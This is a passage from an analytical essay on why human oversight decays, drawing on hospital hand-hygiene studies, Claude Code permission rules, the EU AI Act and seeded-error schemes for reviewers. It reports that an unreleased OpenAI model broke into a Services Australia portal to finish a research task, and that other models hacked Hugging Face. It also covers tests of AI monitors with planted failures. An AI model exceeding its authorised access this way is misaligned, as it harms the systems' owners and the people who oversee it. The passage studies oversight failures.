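Hospitals offer some of the best measurements of how compliance with a rule changes over time. Cleaning one's hands on entering and leaving a patient's room resembles the clerk's check. Both take a moment away from the main job, and the harm from skipping either appears later, if at all, and is hard to trace to one person.

Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, used data on more than 13.7 million occasions when 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals should have cleaned their hands. The caregivers wore radio badges, and sensors on the soap and sanitiser dispensers recorded each use. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When taking a break could mean life or death*, the caregivers knew about the monitoring and the rule. Even so, compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. *The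 impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, gives compliance as about 43 per cent in the first hour and 35 per cent in the last.

Compliance fell more steeply when the work was more intense, and recovered more after longer breaks between shifts. This suggests that fatigue caused most of the decline within a shift, since a change in routine wouldn't disappear after a night's rest. Still, the result shows which task people neglect when they are tired, which is relevant to any company that judges its reviewers by a check made early in their shift.

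The same researchers also studied slower changes, after hospitals began to track the hand hygiene of individual staff. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) followed 71 units in 42 hospitals for up to three and a half years and collected more than 20 million observations. Because the units started monitoring at different times, the researchers could separate its effect from general trends in hand hygiene.

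UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that daily dispenser use per bed rose from 28.4 just before monitoring to 46 at its launch. Use kept rising until the twentieth month, then declined. After three years it was back to its first-month level, still far above the level before monitoring. The researchers calculated that at this pace the remaining gain would take about ten years to disappear.

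Compliance improved for more than a year and a half before it declined, so not every safeguard starts to decay as soon as it is introduced. It improved most in units where it had been higher to begin with. The decline happened while the badges were still recording, so measurement alone didn't prevent it. Staats and colleagues conclude that monitoring needs sustained commitment from managers. That is plausible, though the published summaries don't show whether managers in the declining units had stopped paying attention.

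Nine hospital units stopped monitoring individual staff but kept counting how often the hand-hygiene dispensers were used. Use fell below its level before monitoring began. UCLA Anderson Review reports a fall from 35 to 28.4 times a day, but the second figure may be an error, since it is identical to the starting average for the whole study. The direction isn't in doubt, because Staats and colleagues report it. Their explanation is that monitoring had crowded out the staff's own motivation, leaving little when it ended. But the nine units weren't chosen at random. A hospital that stops monitoring may be losing interest in hand hygiene more generally, and staff would probably notice, which could also explain the fall.

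Under either explanation, a temporary scheme for monitoring reviewers could leave checking worse than it was before. Before starting one, a company should know who will pay for it in its fourth year.

### Standing permissions in Claude Code

Users of AI agents can drop a check permanently with a single setting. In Claude Code, a user who tires of approving commands can create a standing rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had created at least one such rule for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

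Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow any program in a language such as Python, which is much the same because a program can contain any command. These appear to be shares of all active users, in which case almost everyone who made a rule made a broad one. A rule that let the agent run only a code formatter would be a much smaller concession.

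This could be a reasonable response to a better tool. Most commands are harmless, agents make fewer mistakes than they used to, and each prompt interrupts the user's work. Some users may also run the agent in an isolated environment where it can't do much damage. Suppose a developer's time costs 60 dollars an hour, and one command in 10,000 would do 5,000 dollars' worth of damage. The expected damage is 50 cents a command. A five-second glance costs about 8 cents. If it catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's experiment, it prevents about 7 cents of damage, so the developer is right to get rid of a prompt that she only glances at.

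But a careful look would be worthwhile if it took 20 seconds and caught 90 per cent of dangerous commands, because it would cost 33 cents and prevent 45 cents of damage. The developer may still not want to check carefully, because some of the damage falls on other people. If she bears half of it, a careful look saves her only about 22 cents, less than the 33 cents it costs her. Her best choice is then to turn off the prompt, even though her employer would be better off if she checked carefully.

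The figures don't show how many users are in this position. The number of people who have ever created a rule tends to rise even if attitudes don't change, because few people have a reason to delete a rule once they have created it. The figure for sessions without prompts has no earlier value to compare it with. The approval rates don't establish a trend either. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, says that users accept 93 per cent of prompts. Anthropic later gave a figure of 97 per cent, but didn't say whether it had measured both rates in the same way.

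The breadth of the rules is the better evidence of drift. A user adjusting to experience would drop the prompt only for commands that had proved safe. A rule that covers every Python program also covers commands the user has never seen. Anthropic says that many users set up such rules for convenience. Its automated check, auto mode, does not apply them because they could let dangerous commands bypass it. Gusto, which Anthropic names as a customer, adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping checks entirely.

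Unlike drift, replacing manual approval with an automated check is a deliberate decision, and whoever makes it can compare the two methods. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents, and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote that the check would be a clear improvement for people who had turned off approval prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. If a user has a standing rule that approves a broad range of actions and has no automated check, those actions get neither manual nor automated review.

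### When people forget how to check

Erosion also makes each later check harder, because people get worse at tasks they no longer do. Mitchell and colleagues trace this point to Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* (1983). Automation leaves people to deal with its failures but takes over the routine work that kept them skilled enough to do so.

Some direct evidence that using AI may erode skills comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting these growths. They compared 795 examinations done without AI before the tool arrived with 648 done without it afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study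 was observational, so changes in workload or in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall. It also compared only examinations done without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors working with the tool did worse.

In the effort model, a loss of skill lowers the catch rate in two ways, because the reviewer catches fewer errors with each unit of effort and so has less reason to make an effort. In the formula for the fraud course, the clerk's catch rate was *k²pR*, where *k* is the share of errors she finds when she checks fully. If *k* fell by about a fifth, as the doctors' detection rate did, her catch rate would fall by 38 per cent. If a full check also took 50 per cent more effort, because she had to look up what she used to know, her catch rate would fall by 59 per cent in total.

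The other studies are less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but writing an essay isn't the same as checking one. They also cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, which found that experienced developers took shortcuts, such as assuming code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts could reflect lost skill, but they could equally be a sensible way to save time.

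Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a rapid series of actions that the user has to follow, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. These are reasons to doubt that adaptation will be enough, but they don't show how much skill reviewers will lose or how fast, and most of the evidence so far covers months rather than whole careers.

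Turnover can make the loss permanent. Nelson and Winter also described routines as the memory of an organisation, which "remembers by doing". A clerk who spent ten years opening delivery notes could resume the check next week if her manager gave her a reason to. When she retires, her replacement may never have compared a delivery note with an invoice. The company would then have to teach the check before any bonus or penalty could bring it back, and might struggle to find anyone to teach it.

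## What organisations gain from oversight that exists only on paper

Suppose the directors of the payments company learn that their clerks now open one file in ten. They could hire more clerks and insist on full checks, but the written procedure is useful to them as it stands. Large customers want to know whether a person approves every payment, and the company can truthfully tell them, its bank and its insurer that one does. None of them can see how long the clerk spent on a file.

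### Why a company keeps a rule it doesn't follow

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. Having the expected departments and procedures makes an organisation look legitimate, which brings it money and protects it from criticism. When a procedure gets in the way of daily work, the organisation often keeps it formally but works without it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Decoupling lasts longest where nobody inspects the work closely and everyone assumes in good faith that colleagues are doing their jobs. It helps explain why directors may leave things alone even when they know that the clerks have drifted into skipping their checks.

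A company can also follow its procedure faithfully and gain nothing. Suppose the clerks check the order, the delivery note and the earlier invoices for every payment, but most frauds involve a change of bank details, which none of those documents shows. An auditor who asks only whether the clerks opened the files would find nothing wrong. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between means and ends, as opposed to a gap between policy and practice. They argue that it has become the more common and more consequential of the two, as outsiders press organisations to follow their stated policies. Organisations that can't tell whether a procedure works tend to add staff to monitor it and keep reforming it, often diverting resources from their main goals.

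Leaders don't always intend oversight to exist only on paper. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Managers tended to fake compliance when outsiders knew much less than the firm did, but when outsiders wanted conflicting things, the gap tended to emerge without anyone intending it. The payments company is in both situations, because its customers can't see the checking and want payments to be both quick and safe.

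Visible procedures can even change what the law counts as compliance. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, analysed 1,024 American federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to infer fair treatment from the presence of a grievance procedure or an equal-opportunity policy, without asking whether it worked. They were most likely to do this when ruling on something they couldn't observe directly. A court can't directly observe a reviewer's effort either. But judges can look further, as the court in the UnitedHealth case did when it ordered the company to produce naviHealth's records on its reviewers.

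### How a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that officials keep the discretion to override it, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human oversight without defining it. Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies requires. Police officers in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

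An oversight policy whose reviewer doesn't protect anyone can do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use. Green's main example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to consult it as long as they kept their own discretion. It then upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score can only improve sentences by changing some of them, and there is no reason to consult it if it must not change any.

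Oversight also lets an agency's leaders praise an algorithm while distancing themselves from its decisions. Austria's public employment service justified using an algorithm to sort job seekers on the grounds that it was objective and precise. When the public objected, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that a person would review.

Many of the experiments behind Green's first argument used volunteers with little at stake, so the results may reflect low motivation rather than the limits of what people can do. The argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on which is true, because a reviewer who could catch errors but has no reason to try makes a system look just as safe as a reviewer who can't catch them.

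### The person who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how such a reviewer can take the blame after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, misread the other signals, and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Yet the plant's managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves to save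 money.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case is less one-sided than the image of a crumple zone suggests, because the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found failings by both the driver and Uber. The driver had been looking at her phone, and Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about the complacency that sets in when a car mostly drives itself.

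Green describes a similar pattern in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and pointed out that the department had disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

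Having someone to blame can be worth money to a company's leaders. Suppose a fraud that reaches the newspapers costs the payments company $1 million in lost business if the directors have nobody to name, but $400,000 if they can announce that they have dismissed the clerk who approved it. A clerk who reads nothing then saves the company $600,000 each time this happens. A careful clerk may be less convenient, because her written objections would later show that the directors had been warned.

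Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often operators take more than their share of the blame. Elish also allows that this can happen without anyone intending it. A company may appoint a reviewer in good faith and discover only after a disaster that it is useful to have someone to blame.

### Whether a rubber stamp is better than nothing

Organisations should not get rid of reviewers just because they rarely catch anything. Green also opposes removing them, since the algorithms would then run alone. A company that has a clerk, a stop button and a record of approvals can make its oversight effective by changing the clerk's targets, whereas a company that has removed them all would have to rebuild them first, perhaps during a crisis. Gujarat's pollution audits support this view, because reformers could build on the existing audits even though they were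 largely fictional.

The strength of this reply depends on what the organisation would do without the reviewer. Suppose an AI system makes 100 serious errors a year and a half-attentive reviewer catches 10. If the organisation would use the system anyway, removing the reviewer adds 10 errors. But if the directors, a court or a regulator approved the system only because a person would check it, the other 90 errors happen because the reviewer is there. Those 90 must still be weighed against the mistakes people would have made without the AI.

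The cost of the reviewer also matters. In *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, Zanardelli (2025) simulated the economic value of combining people and machines in tasks of varying complexity. In complex tasks, the combination could do best, but only when the people improved the machine's work. When they didn't, it could do worse than people alone or the machine alone, though a simulation can show only that this is possible.

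Green would put the burden of proof on the organisation before it adopts an algorithm. A government agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that agency staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm. This would shift responsibility from the official who approves the algorithm's output to the leaders who chose the algorithm. The process would also be slow, and an agency could turn the evidence into another document written for show.

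### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use, but not paying suppliers. Suppose the company buys an AI system to rank candidates and asks the clerk to review the rankings.

Article 14 sets requirements for the system's provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design must enable the clerk to:

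- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

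Neither article covers the reviewer's workload, her targets or what she gains by checking. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time, and that nobody can properly review 600 candidates a day. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A company could train the clerk, give her a stop button and written authority to use it, and still appraise her on how quickly she clears the queue. The Act deals with failures of knowledge and ability but mostly leaves out failures of incentive.

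McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly how to meet the oversight requirement or how to enforce it. The complaint about enforcement goes too far, because breaches of either article can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. McClune also gives an example suggesting that competence can't guarantee people will do the checking themselves. Several contractors paid by OpenAI to grade its models' answers reportedly lost their jobs for having an AI do the grading.

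Technical standards should eventually fill in some of the detail. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that providers who follow the published standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. This presumption gives them certainty but also creates the conditions Edelman described. If a standard requires a warning about automation bias and a visible stop button, a provider can supply both without anyone measuring whether reviewers catch more errors.

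Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the requirement on automation bias for similar reasons. Providers must make overseers aware of the bias, but this is hard to enforce because a regulator can't easily establish what someone was aware of. The bias also depends on conditions at the deployer's workplace, which the provider doesn't control. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself and not just awareness of it, and they propose that the standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

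AI agents make the requirement harder to interpret. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing overall patterns comes too late to prevent some harms. They want people to set an agent's rules, limits and conditions for escalation in advance, inspect what it did and then revise the rules. They believe this fits Article 14. The incentive problem then shifts to writing the rules and reading the logs, which both take effort. A company could copy a template and never revise it.

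None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to National Law Review, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish their work, but it also means another sixteen months in which companies face no penalty under the Act for poor oversight of stand-alone systems.

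A separate proposal, the European Commission's 2022 draft AI Liability Directive, would have made poor oversight riskier for companies when something went wrong. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some circumstances, courts would also have presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the harm, and the listed breaches included designing a system that people couldn't effectively oversee. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year. New EU rules on defective products cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but they apply to defects in the product, not to careless review by the organisation that uses it. A rejected candidate who blames the clerk's review has to rely mainly on national law, and the company holds most of the evidence.

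### Why sincere leaders still check too little

Directors can believe in oversight and still pay for too little of it, because much of the harm falls on other people. Let *L* now stand for the whole loss from a missed error, including what suppliers and customers lose, and let *s* be the share that the company bears. In the earlier dollar example, the effort that serves everyone was *pL*, up to a maximum of 1. The effort that serves the company is

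*e = spL*.

At an error rate of 0.1 per cent and a loss of 10,000 dollars, the expected loss *pL* is 10 dollars. If the company bears only 5 per cent of the loss, its best choice is an effort of 0.5 instead of full checking. If half of the company's share will surface only after the present directors have left, the directors' share falls to 2.5 per cent and their best choice of effort falls to 0.25.

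Savings also show up sooner and more reliably than losses. Suppose the company saves 150,000 dollars a year by dismissing five of its ten clerks, and this creates a one-in-five chance each year of an extra million-dollar fraud. The decision loses 50,000 dollars a year on average, but in four years out of five the accounts show a gain of 150,000 dollars and no extra fraud, so the directors have reason to think they were right.

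Competition adds to the pressure. If two AI developers release similar models at the same time in a market worth 100, each earns 50. If one releases three weeks earlier, it earns 70 and the other 30. Skipping the last three weeks of safety tests causes expected harm of 30, of which 10 falls on the developer that skips them and 20 on outsiders. The table shows what one developer earns after subtracting its own share of the harm.

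| | Rival tests for four weeks | Rival tests for one week |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests for four weeks | 50 | 30 |
| Developer tests for one week | 60 | 40 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns 10 more by cutting its tests short. If both do so, each earns 40 instead of 50, and outsiders bear harm of 40. A leader who counted the harm to outsiders in full would test for four weeks whatever the rival did. But against a less careful rival, this leader's company would earn 30 to the rival's 60 and have less money for its next model. The leader might then sincerely believe that a careful company can't protect anyone once it has fallen behind, and see that as a reason to test less.

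The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. However, OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions.

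### Shorter tests before release

Companies that develop the most capable AI have the most to gain from speed, and mistakes in their models could harm the largest number of people. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers of OpenAI's newer models had only days, compared with months previously. People familiar with the tests attributed the shorter testing time to competitive pressure.

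OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and told the *Financial Times* that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Software can run in a day tests that once took people weeks, but some dangerous abilities come to light only when a skilled tester has time to explore. Although the reports rely largely on unnamed sources, they are good evidence that the launch date determined how long the tests could run, but they don't establish that the shorter tests missed anything.

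### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an unreleased model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it found a way into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurer, and used the portal to run commands and read internal files. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's statement that it hadn't authorised this and had found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

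Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs | 83 |
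| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been informed | 92 |

The first 54 days probably reflect weak monitoring. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past runs, after learning that its models had hacked Hugging Face, an American technology firm. The next 29 days reveal more about incentives, because by then the company knew about the breach. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company for taking too long.

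Reporting an incident to a government is certain to embarrass a developer, while staying silent harms it only if the incident comes out. Suppose disclosure does the developer 30 units of harm and a discovered cover-up does 100, but outsiders discover only one incident in twenty. Silence then does 5 units of harm on average. Disclosure would be less harmful to the developer only if a discovered cover-up did more than 600 units of harm, or if outsiders discovered more than 30% of incidents. Mandatory reporting, which OpenAI told the Australian inquiry it would support, can raise the penalty for a cover-up but doesn't by itself make incidents easier to find.

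Yet OpenAI did report the breach, apparently before anyone in the Australian government had noticed it. Its security staff may have spent August sorting through other incidents and checking the facts. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The government, which had no product to sell, also took nine days to pass the news upwards, so slow procedures can evidently cause delay without a commercial motive. An Anthropic executive told the same hearing that his company would have given notice within days, but that is easy to say about a rival's incident.

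OpenAI said in its email notice that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Its later public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in between. Either way, Services Australia initially had to rely on an account of the breach from the company responsible for it.

Disclosures continued after the story became public. By 26 September, OpenAI had also reported that its models had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Public attention may have made it riskier to stay silent, or the review of old runs may have reached those cases by then.

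### Pauses and review gates

OpenAI has also slowed down when that was expensive. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

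The August pause is evidence that a written safety policy can have some effect. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI states that a model at the "Critical" level needs sufficient safeguards before the company develops it further. OpenAI chose not to wait for firmer evidence about Astra. But both pauses came after something had gone wrong, which fits the pattern of leaders seeing the savings from light oversight before they see the losses.

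OpenAI has since added checks that don't depend on an incident. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a process in which a model must pass a review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. It calls full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star".

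A review process that every model passes is as hard to interpret as the clerk's approvals. To judge it, outsiders would need to know how often it has delayed a model, who can overrule it, and whether the people who run it answer to the executives who want the model released.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI describes its pause as a competitive disadvantage and argues that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground. OpenAI wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show at each one that their safeguards are adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. In the example of the two developers, such an agreement would raise each one's earnings from 40 to 50, so a company could support it out of self-interest as well as concern for safety. The proposal does not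 specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

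## Seeded errors and random checks

The clerk's manager can't tell from her approvals how well she checks, because he doesn't know how many of the payments were wrong. He would know about some of the wrong ones if the company had planted them. Seeded errors are known errors that an organisation places among a reviewer's ordinary work, to measure how many she catches and to reward her for catching them.

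### Paying for known errors

Yin and colleagues, who proved that pay based on final accuracy can't sustain checking as AI errors become rare, propose seeded errors as the remedy. In their scheme, each item in the queue has a probability *r* of being a seed, on which the AI's output is deliberately wrong. The reviewer knows *r* but not which items are seeds. If she corrects one, she earns a bonus *b*, which is worth *u(b)* to her. Her effort *e* again catches an error with probability *q(e)* and costs her *c(e)*, so her expected payoff from an item is

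*r q(e) u(b) − c(e)*.

She adds effort until the last bit brings in exactly what it costs:

*r u(b) q′(e) = c′(e)*.

Here *r* replaces the AI's error rate *p*, which had the same role under pay for accuracy. The company can choose *r* freely, whereas raising *p* would require using a worse AI.

In the dollar example, *q(e)* is *e*, *c(e)* is *e²/2* and *u(b)* is *b*, so the clerk's effort is *rb*. If 5 per cent of the items in her queue are seeds and she earns a 10-dollar bonus for each one she catches, she chooses an effort of 0.5 and catches half of them. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 dollars, or 25 cents an item, whether the AI errs once in ten payments or once in ten thousand. Under the per-item accuracy rule, the same effort would cost the company nearly 5 dollars an item at the higher error rate and nearly 5,000 dollars at the lower one.

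If the company seeded errors in 1 per cent of items and paid a 50-dollar bonus for each one caught, a risk-neutral clerk would have the same incentive with only a fifth as many seeded errors. But her pay would depend more on luck, and the company would learn less about her catch rate.

If each seed costs 5 dollars to make and check, that adds another 25 cents an item. Ten seeds a day also take up to 20 minutes of the clerk's time, worth two or three cents an item, which brings the total cost of the scheme to about 53 cents an item. If a miss costs the company 10,000 dollars and the error rate is 0.1 per cent, catching half the errors saves almost 5 dollars an item. Under the scheme, the clerk's incentive to check no longer weakens when real errors are rare, but her checking is still worth less to the company, and below about one error in ten thousand the scheme costs more than it saves.

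In the model, the reviewer has to supply the right answer. If a clerk only had to stop wrong payments to earn the bonus, she could stop all 200 and collect 100 dollars a day without opening a file. The company should therefore pay the bonus only when she identifies the error, and also count how often she stops payments it knows to be sound.

Platforms that pay people to label data already use items with known answers, often called gold questions, to screen workers and decide bonuses and penalties. Gold questions work less well when an AI fills in a suggested answer first, because a worker can pass by accepting a correct suggestion without checking it.

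### Making a convincing error

The simplest way to make a seed is to alter the AI's output before the reviewer sees it. The payments company could take a sound proposal and change two digits of the bank account number. This is quick and easy to repeat, but the change has to look like a mistake the AI might make. A change to an amount also has to be the right size, because a clerk might reasonably ignore an invoice that is wrong by a few cents and would notice one that is wrong by a factor of a hundred without checking anything.

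Alternatively, the company can reuse real mistakes by the AI that somebody later corrected. Nothing in the AI's output then shows that the error was planted. But a company with a reliable AI has few past mistakes to reuse. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two kinds of seed. They add that seeds needn't match natural errors perfectly in tasks such as proofreading, where finding an error takes much more work than correcting it.

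Good seeded errors can take skill to create. *Tampered ML* (2026) inserted a subtle flaw into each of a set of experiment designs from published machine-learning papers, to test whether AI models would notice. Human reviewers first validated the flaws by comparing each altered design with the original, choosing the sounder one, and then judging whether the flaw was fair and consequential. A company that seeded errors without validating them might penalise clerks for approving payments that were arguably fine.

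### Simulated reviewers

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on simulated reviewers, who chose their effort by the formula above. The goal was to estimate a statistic as precisely as possible on a fixed budget. In one experiment, an AI predicted how respondents to a Pew survey had rated Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messages after the 2020 election, and reviewers corrected a sample of the predictions. In the other, the statistic measured how a chemical modification of proteins relates to protein regions that have no fixed structure.

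The scheme needed about 80 per cent less money than the alternatives to reach the same precision with the survey data, and about 70 per cent less with the protein data. It still had an advantage when the simulated reviewers valued money much less than the scheme's designer assumed. The savings are in statistical estimation, and part of them comes from choosing which items to send for review. They don't show that a company could cut the cost of its reviewers by 80 per cent, or that real reviewers would catch more dangerous errors.

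### Fake guns and inserted cancers

Evidence about real people comes from jobs in which they search for something rare. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, a message reveals that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 per cent of these images, and that earlier studies found rates of about 80 to 90 per cent. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

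Those rates may overstate how well the screeners perform. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) cites a miss rate as high as 95 per cent for baggage screeners. That figure seems to come from covert tests, in which a tester tries to get a weapon through the whole checkpoint, so some of the failures may have had other causes than misread X-rays. But covert tests also include ways of hiding a weapon that projected images leave out.

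The most careful study is Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, the researchers inserted 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 30 per cent of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent.

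The radiologists had the skill to find most of these cancers. All six laboratory readers found 7 of the 15 that the clinic had missed, and at least one reader found each of the other 8. Evans and colleagues doubt that low motivation explains the misses, since the radiologists had more reason to care when they thought a real patient was waiting. People miss more targets when targets are rare, because they search less thoroughly or want stronger evidence before they report one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that, in the original laboratory experiment, misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent as the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

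Seeds might therefore help even without a bonus, by making errors less rare. In the clerk's queue, they would raise the share of wrong payments from one in a thousand to about one in twenty. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search screens of Ls for a T, which appeared on only one screen in ten. Students found more of the Ts when the researchers added 50 screens that always contained one and gave feedback on them. A later experiment suggested that the improvement came from students believing that Ts were more common, not from the feedback alone.

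Seeds look less useful when compared with a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared one reader whose work included many openly announced test images with two readers who each saw every image, keeping each reader's workload the same. In the more realistic of its two experiments, the test images led people to report more targets but also raise more false alarms, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets was about the same. Only 14 people did the initial reading in each experiment, but the result is a reason for caution about dropping a second reviewer to make room for seeds.

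AI companies have mostly used seeded errors to test software. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that their employer, Apollo Research, has planted failures in records of real AI agents' work to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors miss. They know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used seeded errors once, but not in anyone's real work.

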